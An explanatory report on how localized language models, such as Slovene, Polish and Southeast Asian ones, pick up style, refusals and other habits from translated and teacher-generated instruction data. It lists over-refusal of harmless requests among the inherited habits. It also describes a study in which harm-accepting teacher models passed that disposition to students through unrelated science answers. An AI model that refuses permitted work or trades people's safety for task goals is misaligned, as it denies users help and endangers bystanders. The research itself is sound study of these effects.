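# Assistant behavior that localized language models inherit from translated and distilled instruction data

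## What localized models are and how instruction data shapes them

A localized model is a language model built or adapted to serve one country, language or region. Singapore's SEA-LION family covers Southeast Asian languages, Apertus comes from Swiss public institutions, Jais focuses on Arabic, and PLLuM and GaMS serve Polish and Slovene. Like ChatGPT, these models answer questions, draft letters and decline some requests. They learn this behavior from examples, but native speakers of most languages have written very few. Developers therefore translate English examples or have a stronger model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, write them. These examples retain phrasing, manners and rules from the original language or model, which the localized model can also learn.

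The case for localizing language models starts from how English-centric the widely used ones are. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, generate 100,000 unprompted passages each, and identified the language of every passage. The share of English was far higher than in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that is about 40% English. The method is indirect, but for Llama 2, a Meta model whose language mix is public, its ranking of languages agreed well with the published one. Frontier companies also localize their own products. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which follows a rule that localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

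### From base model to assistant

A localized model starts as a base model, which only predicts text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It does not reliably answer questions, and may well continue a question with more questions.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments written in part by people who worked on SEA-LION and Apertus, describes building a model either from scratch or by training an open-weight model further. The Apertus team trained from scratch once Switzerland had a large enough public supercomputer. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION from scratch because the license of the obvious starting point, Meta's first LLaMA, prohibited commercial use. It switched to open-weight models when better licenses appeared and frontier models had grown beyond what the team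 could match with text it could legally use.

Slovene shows why most small languages end up on the second route. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) estimate that around 40 billion tokens of authentic Slovene text are available, compared with the 30 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 4. So they continued pretraining the 12-billion-parameter base version of Google's Gemma 3 on about 140 billion tokens. The mix included English, to preserve what the model had already learned, and Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian, which are close enough to Slovene to help.

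The next step is instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of a request and a good answer, called instruction data. The Slovene model, GaMS3, went through two rounds with about 200,000 examples in total. The first round covered varied tasks and the second covered conversation.

Many builders then add preference optimization, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers. *Apertus* (2025) and *Jais 2* (2026) both describe such a stage, which in *Jais 2* follows instruction tuning on more than 20 million pairs. The Slovene team left it out because it had no Slovene preference data. In Poland, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) report in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* that they used over 40,000 hand-annotated examples. Other models can also supply the preferences. For the Traditional Chinese model in *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a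 Single Consumer GPU* (2025), a small GPT-4 model wrote the preferred answers, and the rejected ones were answers in which the builders' own model had mixed languages or strayed from the source. A localized model can therefore pick up a frontier model's manner at this stage too.

Training stages now also overlap, so a model may have trained on a great many assistant answers before its builders begin what they call instruction tuning. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), which starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, puts instruction data in five Southeast Asian languages into continued pretraining and samples it more heavily than anything else in the mix. Afterwards the builders combine ordinary instruction tuning with on-policy training, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger model scores them token by token. GaMS3 was also trained on translated instruction examples during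 its last round of continued pretraining.

### What instruction tuning rewards

The training objective is short enough to write out. In the form that Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, give it, I is the request, T(I) is the same request set in the model's chat format, Y is the training answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of the answer given the request, which splits into a sum over the answer's tokens:

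L(θ) = −log P(Y | T(I); θ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | T(I), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Training adjusts θ to make this number small across the whole dataset. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss measures only how probable the model makes this exact string, not whether the answer is true, courteous or idiomatic.

Suppose a training example pairs a request for the capital of Poland with the answer "Great question! The capital of Poland is Warsaw." A model that puts nearly all its probability on the single word "Warsaw" is correct but still has a high loss. To lower the loss, training has to raise the probability of the compliment and the full sentence.

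Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Matching the teacher's stock opening lowers the student's loss, just as matching its facts does. The opening may be easier to learn, because it recurs across thousands of answers while most individual facts appear in only a few.

Instruction data also shapes punctuation and capitalization. In Polish emails, the line after the greeting starts with a lowercase letter, and no comma separates the closing formula from the signature. Early versions of the PLLuM models alternated between this convention and the English one. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 well-written examples were enough to make the models follow the Polish convention consistently. The training loss is computed the same way for either convention, so a hundred emails with English punctuation might have taught the models the English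 one instead.

The formula sums over only the answer's tokens, so a model trained on clumsily translated answers learns to produce similar text. A clumsily translated request affects the model only as context.

Chen and colleagues discuss the "superficial alignment hypothesis", according to which a strong base model already has its knowledge from pretraining and mostly learns a response format from instruction tuning. If this is right, foreign facts in a translated dataset may leave little trace in the model, but the manner of its responses could still carry over, because manner is part of the format that instruction tuning changes.

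### Why native data is scarce

Native data is instruction data that speakers of the target language wrote from scratch. It is scarce even in languages with plenty of news articles and parliamentary records, because people seldom write out a request followed by a complete, helpful answer unless someone asks them to. Volunteers around the world spent a year writing such examples for Aya, the best-known multilingual collection. Chen and colleagues used Aya's training examples for three of the world's most widely spoken languages and had only 3,854 in Spanish, 3,944 in Chinese and 423 in Russian.

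Human-written instruction data is scarcer for smaller languages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, found essentially no large-scale, human-written Greek instruction data with a commercial license. Aya's Greek portion has millions of rows, but people annotated only hundreds of them, and the rest came from machine translation or templates. For Wolof, a West African language, even ordinary digital text is hard to find. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes translating public instruction sets with Google Translate, after two native speakers had rated a sample of 50 translated sentences. The paper calls the translated data imperfect and uses it alongside native and bilingual material.

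Funding can fix part of this. With money from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the PLLuM project hired and trained annotators who wrote or adapted about 47,000 instructions. Yet for an earlier SEA-LION release, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, used 5 million pairs that Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models had generated, roughly a hundred times as many.

Instruction data is plentiful in English. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) finds that Tulu, a large open instruction set, is 95.4% English, with Russian next at 1.5%. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as still predominantly English-centric. Developers with better multilingual data rarely share it. Pęzik and colleagues note that most open-weight models are released without the instructions used to train them.

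That leaves a builder on a modest budget with two options, and the Slovene team used both. It translated English examples and had GPT-4o and Gemini write new ones directly in Slovene. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who had to rely mostly on translation, acknowledge the risk of translationese, wording that is grammatical but carries traces of the language it came from. They expect instruction tuning to build translationese into the model's behavior, and they do not claim to have solved the problem.

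Hiring native writers does not entirely remove outside influence either. Pęzik and colleagues observe that people who write instruction data have to learn the style of chatbot answers, which is now a register of its own. ChatGPT may already have influenced a Polish annotator's idea of a good answer.

### Three possible origins of a habit

If a Slovene assistant refuses to answer a harmless question, or opens a letter with a stock phrase that only makes sense in English, the instruction data is the obvious possible cause. There are two other possible causes, and they need different fixes.

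The first is pretraining text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activations of tuned models that separates their usual assistant character from other roles they can play. When the researchers added that direction to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, the models' completions of openings such as "My job is to" shifted toward helpful human roles, such as therapists and consultants. So some of the assistant's character draws on people in the pretraining text, and instruction tuning builds on it.

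The languages that dominate pretraining can also affect a model's style. Pęzik and colleagues attribute unnatural phrasing to them, quoting a GPT-4-style Polish email that opens by hoping the message finds the professor in good health, an English formula that sounds wrong in Polish. Continued pretraining on local text may not fix this, because some of that text is itself translated. In the first stage of continued pretraining for GaMS3, about 90% of the tokens came from English Wikipedia paired with a machine translation into Slovene.

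The second is an earlier assistant version of the same weights. Developers usually release an open-weight model both as a base model and as an "instruct" version that is already an assistant, and many localizers start from the latter. Ng and colleagues built one SEA-LION model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Continued pretraining reduced its ability to follow instructions. After their own tuning, they merged the model's parameters with those of Meta's original assistant, partly to recover the original's helpful manner. A habit of Meta's assistant could therefore survive even if it appeared in none of the examples the Singapore team used.

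A model's name rarely shows whether it was built on a base or an instruct version. Among the Japanese models that Takase and Honda examined, ABEJA's and ELYZA's both started from the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, while bakeneko started from the base version. If all three showed the same odd refusal, it could have a different source in bakeneko than in the other two.

The third origin is the instruction data, together with any preference data. The clean way to test for its influence is to hold the starting weights fixed and change only the data, as Chen and colleagues did by tuning the same base models on equal amounts of native and translated examples. Reports on finished localized models seldom include such a comparison, since their builders want one good model and have little reason to train a second, deliberately worse one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say they cannot cleanly separate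 the limits of their base model from those of their data. A habit in a finished model is therefore weak evidence about its cause, unless the habit itself points to the source, as when a model gives another company's product as its own name.

The behaviors that a localized model might inherit in these ways fall into five groups:

- unnatural phrasing, including translationese and borrowed formulas;
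- broken tasks, where translation has spoiled the exercise or left it with facts from another country;
- refusals, above all over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one;
- politeness, including the forms of address that many languages require and English lacks;
- mistaken identity, where a model's identity claim, its statement of its own name or maker, names the wrong one.

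## How translated and model-generated instruction sets are made

Many of the instruction sets behind localized models derive from one English collection, Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in March 2023. It contains 52,000 requests and answers that an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated. *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the builders started with 175 human-written instructions, repeatedly showed the model a few of them, asked it for more, and kept a new instruction only if its wording differed enough from what they already had.

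A second version, in which GPT-4 answered the same requests, appeared within weeks. *Phoenix* (2023), an early multilingual project, used that version's English and Chinese answers. Builders often add Dolly, a set of 15,000 English pairs that employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand.

A builder can translate whole English request-response pairs, or translate only the requests and have a teacher model answer them in the target language. A builder can also work without English examples, either by having a teacher model write whole pairs or by taking real local text as the response and writing a request to fit it.

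An invented example with Polish as the target language helps to compare the four methods. A user requests, in English, a short email to a manager declining Thursday's meeting. The English answer reads: "Hi Mark, I hope this email finds you well. Unfortunately, I can't join Thursday's meeting. Could we talk on Friday instead? Best, Anna."

### Translating the request and the answer

Translation turns a complete English pair into a complete Polish pair. In the constructed example, the Polish email keeps the structure and polite phrases of the English one, including the wish that the message finds Mark well. A system that translates one line at a time might also render "Best," as "Najlepsze," which means "the best ones", because nothing else on that line shows that it is a closing. The localized model then learns to produce the Polish email.

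For Okapi, Lai and colleagues extended Alpaca to 158,000 English examples and had ChatGPT translate them, including the answers, into 26 languages. They gave ChatGPT each example as a record with labeled fields and instructed it to leave the labels and any program code unchanged and to write text that native speakers would find natural. They translated the answers rather than generating them directly in each language because they considered ChatGPT less reliable outside English, where they expected more invented facts, bias and toxic content.

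In *TaCo*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2023) used Google Cloud Translation to translate Dolly and the GPT-4 version of Alpaca into 132 languages, creating a dataset called MITS. To check quality, they translated 1,000 sentences from each of four languages back into English and compared the results with the originals. This catches lost meaning but is a poor test for translationese, because a stiff, literal translation is easy to turn back into the original.

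Guanaco-33B, an open assistant tuned mainly for English, was also trained on the data. After ordinary instruction tuning on the translated pairs, its answers had broken grammar, invented facts and repeated sentences. GPT-4 scored them at 39% for Nepali and 47% for Persian. The scores rose to 88% and 84% when the training answers had the model translate the request into English, answer in English, and then translate that answer back. The translated data may not be the main cause of the poor results, since Guanaco had probably seen little of these languages before. The new method also made the model worse at poetry and rhyme in the target language, because it was working from English.

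A chatbot used as a translator may also carry out an instruction instead of translating it, which a conventional translation system does not do, because instruction tuning has taught the chatbot to follow requests. Given "Write a short email declining Thursday's meeting", it may write the email. Kim and Park (2024), in *InstaTrans*, measured this with 120 Alpaca examples translated into Korean. GPT-4 scored each translation from 0 to 100 for completeness, meaning whether it kept both the request and the answer. GPT-4's own translations averaged 69, against 82 for Google's translator. GPT-4's average rose to 87 when Kim and Park told it not to follow the instructions in the text and gave it the text as a list of sentences to translate.

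Google's translator instead struggled with exercises in correcting a faulty sentence, scoring 75 for completeness but only 51 for whether the result still contained meaningful information. If a translator fixes the error while translating, the exercise has nothing left to correct.

### Translating the request and letting a teacher answer

This method translates only the request. The teacher model receives it in Polish and answers in Polish, so the reply is not translated from an English email. In the constructed example, the teacher would probably close with "Pozdrawiam", the usual Polish equivalent of "Regards". The teacher's habits still shape the answer, however. It might open by hoping the email finds Mark well, if it writes emails that way in every language, and it might leave a bracketed blank for the sender's name.

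Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) built *Bactrian-X*, the best-known set of this kind. They used Google Translate to translate the 67,000 requests in Alpaca and Dolly into 51 languages, then had GPT-3.5 answer them in April 2023. With the English originals, this came to 3.4 million pairs in 52 languages. They said they didn't translate the answers because doing so might produce translationese and a non-native style of answering, and because it was expensive. Translating the requests cost about $10,000 and generating the answers about $3,000. The answers are roughly three times as long as the requests, so translating them at the same rate would have cost about $30,000.

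The weakness of this method is that the teacher model may be less proficient in some languages. Li and colleagues had native speakers rate the answers in six languages. In Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese, over 80% of answers received one of the top two grades out of four, while a significant proportion of the Tamil and Burmese answers received low grades. In preliminary tests, Upadhayay and Behzadan found that GPT-3.5 often mixed similar languages, such as Sanskrit and Hindi.

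Lai and colleagues used ChatGPT to translate because they did not trust it to answer in other languages. In the same year, Li and colleagues had it write the answers because they wanted to avoid translated prose, but they left a comparison of the two methods to future work. *Phoenix* had already used both methods together, partly because a translated answer can be wrong when the request calls for output in a particular language.

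### Letting a teacher write both

In this method, the teacher model writes both a new request and its answer, based on a description of the task and usually a few example pairs. Alpaca was made this way in English, and the method works in any language the teacher writes well.

*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) includes a typical prompt. It tells the teacher model to write a challenging but solvable task in the target language, from one of ten categories such as role-play, grammar correction or step-by-step instructions, and to make the content culturally appropriate. The prompt then gives examples to show patterns and tells the teacher not to copy them.

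When the teacher model writes both the request and the answer, it might produce a request to decline a meeting with a Polish housing cooperative, a setting that few English datasets would contain. Or it might produce another email to a manager called Mark, because its examples came from an office in the English-speaking world. The pair has no source text whose wording could carry over. But if the teacher misunderstands a local custom, the request and the answer can contain the same mistake, and a check on whether the answer fits the request would not find it.

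Some dataset builders give the teacher model a document to work from so that the instruction-response pair includes local facts, though the teacher still writes the prose. Miranda and colleagues mention a Thai project that used Wikipedia articles this way.

### Starting from real local text

The remaining method reverses the order. It begins with something a person wrote in the target language, treats that text as the answer, and invents a request that it could plausibly satisfy. Indurthi, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multilingual Instruction Finetuning via Linguistically Natural and Diverse Datasets*, worked it out for Telugu, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish. If R is the local text, their pipeline runs as follows:

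1. Select R from a large web archive or from the answers in existing datasets, and discard duplicates and low-quality fragments.
2. Translate it into English: R_en = MT(R).
3. Have a language model, here Llama 3 70B, write an English request for it: I_en = LLM(R_en).
4. Have the same model score how well I_en and R_en fit together, and drop pairs below a threshold.
5. Translate the request back into the original language: I = MT(I_en).

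Each training pair (I, R) consists of a request, I, and an answer, R, which is the original local-language text. The builders use an English version of the answer only to produce the request, then discard it. Any translationese is therefore in the request, and the model learns to produce unaltered local prose. About a million text fragments per language yielded roughly 500,000 pairs.

For the constructed example, R might be a sample letter from a Polish careers website, in which the writer declines a meeting because of a trade fair in Poznań. The derived request could be "Write a polite email declining a meeting". The Polish would be sound throughout, but because the request does not mention a trade fair, the pair would teach the model to make up a reason for being absent. The scoring step is meant to remove poor matches, though a judge may well let this one pass. Supply is also limited because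 people seldom publish their work emails. News paragraphs are much easier to find, but they aren't written for a reader who has asked for help.

Indurthi and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B on their own pairs, on translated pairs from the multilingual collection Aya, and on Aya's templated pairs, which wrap existing datasets in fixed request wordings. On a news summarization test in the four languages, the model trained on local text scored 17.6% higher than the one trained on translations, with about a fifth as much data. The summaries in that test are native prose, which favors a model trained on local text. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, which depends much less on style, the gain was about 7%.

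### The public sets of 2023 and 2024

| Set | Released | Languages | Size | Origin of the requests | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | March 2023 | English | 52,000 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 |
| Alpaca, GPT-4 version | April 2023 | English, Chinese | 52,000 per language | Alpaca | GPT-4 |
| Bactrian-X | May 2023 | 52 | 3.4 million | Alpaca and Dolly, through Google Translate | GPT-3.5; original answers for English |
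| Okapi | July 2023 | 26 | 158,000 per language | Alpaca and an extension, through ChatGPT | The same, through ChatGPT |
| MITS | November 2023 | 132 | 67,000 per language | Alpaca and Dolly, through Google Cloud Translation | GPT-4 and Dolly answers, through the same service |
| Aya Dataset | February 2024 | 65 | 204,114 | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| Aya Collection | February 2024 | 114 | 513 million | Templates and machine translation | Existing datasets, many of them machine-translated |

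Two resources share the name Aya, and "trained on Aya" can refer to either. In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report that 2,997 people in 119 countries contributed to the human-made dataset, some by writing new pairs and others by correcting existing ones. The Aya Collection is about 2,500 times as large. Its builders applied templates written by fluent speakers to 44 existing datasets and translated 19 more into 101 languages with NLLB, an open translation model that works sentence by sentence. In the four languages that Indurthi and colleagues examined, translated pairs outnumber templated ones, by more than two to one in Hindi and Spanish.

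Aya's contributors also rated samples from each source with a thumbs up or down. New pairs written by volunteers had the highest average approval, about 81%. xP3, an older set made from templates, had the lowest, about 50%. The translated sets averaged above 50%, so the raters found many machine translations acceptable.

### What localized models used in 2025 and 2026

Reports on newer localized models mostly describe data mixtures, and the teachers are now often open-weight models rather than ChatGPT. According to a survey by Miranda and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 32B generated most of SEA-LION's data in English and Google's Gemma 2 27B then translated it into Southeast Asian languages, so a Thai or Khmer answer in that data has Qwen's content and Gemma's phrasing.

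The EuroLLM team gave a model a document, a target language and a task category, and asked it to write an instruction. The model was either Meta's Llama 3 or an earlier version of EuroLLM. Using the earlier version does not make the data free of outside influence, because that version had already been trained. The team also used translated pairs.

The same survey describes Pragyaan, a dataset for ten Indian languages that combines translations by a language model with new pairs that a model generated from native examples. It also covers the Urdu model Alif, whose builders used a modified Alpaca procedure and replaced the usual seed instructions with culturally relevant ones. The new seeds change what the requests are about, but it is less clear whether they change the manner of the answers, since a model still writes them.

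Smaller projects, such as the Greek, Wolof and Slovene ones, rely more on translation. Poland's PLLuM is unusual because it paid people to do a large share of the work. Its 77,000 custom instructions include organic ones, synthetic ones and ones converted from existing datasets (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, *PLLuM*, 2025).

*EUROALPACA* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) adapted a cleaned version of Alpaca for 50 European languages and regional varieties, more than three years after the original release. Requests that text-davinci-003 generated in early 2023 therefore still shape the training data for new models.

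### Which teacher works best

Builders tend to choose the largest or highest-scoring model available to them as a teacher. Miranda and colleagues tested whether this is wise by comparing ten teachers in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese: three sizes of Gemma 3, two of Llama 3.1, two IBM Granite models, Cohere's Command A and Aya Expanse 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

Each teacher produced data in three ways, which the paper calls Generate, Translate and Respond. In Generate, the teacher wrote both the request and the answer. In Translate, it translated an English request into the target language and then answered it. In Respond, it answered a request that already existed in that language. For every combination of teacher and language, the researchers collected 10,500 pairs, split equally among the three methods, and trained a student from the base model OLMo 3 7B. They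 did this three times. Including the follow-up experiments, the study comprises 240 students and more than 1.4 million examples.

Its measure, the Polyglot Score, has two halves. One describes the data and averages four standardized quantities:

Intrinsic = average of z(dₓ), z(d_y), z(−log(1 + PPL)) and z(R)

Here dₓ and d_y are the diversity of the requests and answers, and z(·) expresses a value in standard deviations from the mean. PPL is perplexity, which is low when the base model finds an answer predictable. R is a grade from 1 to 5 that another language model gives for fluency, cultural fit and helpfulness. The other half describes the student. For each of three benchmarks, covering culture and facts, chat, and mathematics, it measures how much of a known gap the student closed:

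Gap recovered = (student − base) / (reference − base)

The reference is OLMo's own instruction-tuned version, so a value of 1 means that the student improved on the base model as much as the reference did. The final score is the average over the benchmarks plus the intrinsic half, standardized again so that an average teacher scores 0.

Gemma 3 27B came first with 0.73, followed by Aya Expanse 32B with 0.71. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.47, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14 and ranked ninth. Neither a teacher's size nor its average benchmark result significantly predicted its score. With only ten teachers, the comparison could have missed a real but modest effect, but the result is enough to cast doubt on choosing a teacher by size alone.

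The data itself was a better guide. Four combinations of its measured properties, chiefly the diversity and length of the requests and the fluency and diversity of the answers, accounted for 93% of the variation in the data measures. Such combinations explained about 66% of the variation in student performance in a held-out test. Even that figure may be too high, because the test cases came from a random split, so the same teachers and languages could appear on both sides. The method also treats low perplexity as a sign of quality throughout, so a teacher can score well by using predictable stock phrases, including the kind that make a Polish email sound foreign.

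No method of producing data was best for every language and teacher. In German, Generate gave the best result for all three teachers tested. In Arabic, Respond was the best method for Gemma 3 27B and the worst for Aya Expanse. Language mattered more than method or teacher. Nine of the ten teachers scored below zero in Arabic, while all ten scored above zero in German and Spanish. Scores tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, although six languages is a small sample. Teachers therefore tended to be weakest in the languages with the least text, where builders depend on them most.

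A teacher from the same model family as the student ranked first or second for three of the four base models tested, with Llama as the exception. The score itself may partly explain this, since a base model is likely to predict text from related models well.

In a follow-up experiment relevant to the disagreement between Okapi and Bactrian-X, Miranda and colleagues compared three ways of converting 10,000 English pairs into Arabic, German and Indonesian. The average score was 0.85 when a small version of NLLB translated both request and answer, 0.80 when it translated the request and Gemma 3 27B answered, and 1.36 when Gemma translated the request and answered it. When NLLB translated the request, then, having a strong teacher answer was no better than translating the answer. They conclude that unnatural requests are the bottleneck. The student's training loss covers only the answer, but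 a clumsy request can lead the teacher to write a worse answer. A larger translation model might have narrowed the gap, so the experiment is stronger evidence against careless translation of requests than against conventional translators in general.

The researchers then tested their advice on Tagalog, a language they had not used to develop it. They tuned Gemma 3 4B on 10,000 examples from different sources and evaluated it on FilBench, a benchmark for Filipino languages. Public Tagalog data, mostly translated Alpaca examples from Upadhayay and Behzadan, gave a score of 47.2, compared with 47.7 for data from GPT-4o mini and 49.5 for data from Gemma 3 27B. The differences are small, and Google's own assistant version of Gemma 3 12B scored 54.0.

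The gap was wider when a native speaker on the research team rated 50 examples from each of three teacher models on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced them. Gemma 3 27B received 4.1 for fluency, GPT-4o mini 2.8 and Aya Expanse 2.5, although Aya Expanse had the second-highest score across the six main languages. A developer may learn more from having a native speaker spend an afternoon reviewing a sample of the data than from the overall ranking.

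### What the terms of use allow

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar clauses. The Stanford researchers cited OpenAI's clause as one reason for limiting Alpaca to non-commercial use. It is unclear whether a national project's free Slovene assistant would count as a competitor to ChatGPT, which also works in Slovene. The terms are a contract with OpenAI's customers, so they do not clearly bind someone who only downloads a dataset that a customer has published.

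A dataset's license does not always show which models produced its text. Singh and colleagues list Alpaca and Bactrian-X among the datasets whose licenses exclude commercial use, but list Okapi as allowing it. Yet Okapi contains Alpaca's examples, which one OpenAI model generated and another, ChatGPT, translated.

Open-weight teachers are not subject to the closed providers' terms, but they have their own licenses. Of the models Miranda and colleagues tested, IBM's Granite has the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 have custom licenses from Google and Meta. Cohere releases Aya Expanse and Command A for non-commercial use only. A company that wants to sell its localized model would therefore need Cohere's permission to use the second-best teacher in the ranking.

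## How a teacher model's habits pass to a student

A localized model trained on GPT-4's answers usually learns only from their text. The training data contains the tokens GPT-4 produced, but not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives.

Suppose a teacher opens 60% of its emails by wishing the reader good health. That rate is visible only across many emails, and a student trained on ten thousand of them will come close to it. But the data includes only behavior that the requests bring out, so a dataset of recipes contains no examples of how the teacher declines a question about explosives.

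Most experiments on what passes from teacher to student use general-purpose models and either English text or strings of numbers. They show what a student can inherit, but because they did not test localized models, they don't establish which habits any Slovene or Thai assistant has picked up.

### Style and facts

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which holds that knowledge and abilities come from pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches format. To test it, they tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human raters liked its answers at least as much as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to answers from the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

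Very few examples seemed to be enough to teach particular habits. Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant declining a request and explaining why. The tuned model responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive requests it was tested on, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Some of that caution may have come from pretraining. Adding 30 sample conversations greatly improved the model's ability to hold a conversation over several turns.

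In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested what student models gain from imitating ChatGPT. They collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. To measure style, the researchers compared each answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same question. As a benchmark, they compared two ChatGPT answers to the same question.

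| Measure of style | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Training on general ChatGPT conversations did not make the student more factually accurate. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on the factual questions in Natural Questions fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Style may explain part of the drop, since the test requires an exact match and a chatty answer can fail even when it is correct. When Gudibande and colleagues instead used about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written to resemble the test, the score rose to 27%. Facts and skills can therefore pass to a student if the data covers them closely, while general conversations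 are enough to pass on style.

The imitation models also became less toxic as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. Meta pretrained LLaMA separately from OpenAI's ChatGPT, so a student can pick up habits that are visible in the text without sharing a pretrained model with its teacher.

Later work supports the hypothesis's claim about style but weakens its claim about ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), style and formatting errors dropped after 100 examples and then leveled off, but reasoning kept improving with more examples. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), base models given only the shallow part of what alignment changes became safe and non-toxic, but still lagged behind fully aligned models in mathematics and truthfulness.

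Some of the disagreement is about what terms mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis's original statement never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities". Some supporters therefore cite how few examples tuning needs, others cite how few parameters it changes, and critics can choose a reading that is easy to refute.

The part about style matters most for a localized model, and it is consistent with the Polish team's experience of teaching email punctuation with fewer than 100 examples.

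### Imprinting

Lists and summary paragraphs are visible in the training text. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a teacher's disposition can also pass to a student through answers on unrelated subjects.

Researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to avoid harm and the other to accept it. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to go ahead.

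The models were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and has to choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, faster routes would halve a fleet's delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. A model's harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which it chooses the safe option. It was 51% for the original Qwen3-32B, 25% for the harm-accepting version and 56% for the harm-avoiding one.

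All versions then answered science and general reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept 6,943 questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers. The training sets therefore had the same questions and no wrong answers, harmful requests or refusals. The students were IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-7B, whose base differs from the teacher's. The researchers repeated the procedure with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table gives each student's harm avoidance in percent, and the gap in percentage points between the students of the two opposed teachers.

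| Teacher | Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
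| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |

With the Qwen teachers, every student moved in the expected direction, including the two from other companies. Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students with two more random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of the trained parameters. The gap remained highly significant each time, but the figures in the table were the largest of the three. The gap averages about 23 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 for Granite.

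The Mistral teachers had much less influence than the Qwen teachers, and the researchers did not isolate the reason. A weaker contrast between the Mistral teachers explains little of the difference, since they were 27 points apart in harm avoidance, compared with 31 for the Qwen pair. Family resemblance between teacher and student does not explain it either, because the Mistral student responded more to the Qwen teachers than to the Mistral ones.

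Localizers do not usually modify their teachers, so the column for the original teacher is closest to their situation. Training on ordinary science answers from the original Qwen3-32B raised harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points. Answers from the original Mistral model raised it in Granite but lowered it in Qwen2.5-7B, even though Mistral was slightly more harm-avoiding than Qwen2.5-7B. Distillation can change a student's decisions in areas the training data doesn't cover, and the direction is hard to predict from the teacher alone.

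Refusals did not follow the same pattern. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, the students of the harm-avoiding teacher were not consistently stricter than those of the harm-accepting one. The two teachers also hardly differed on these tests. This shows that a model that is more cautious as a manager is not automatically stricter as an assistant, but it provides little evidence about whether students would inherit their teachers' refusals if the teachers differed in them.

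### Which words carry the difference

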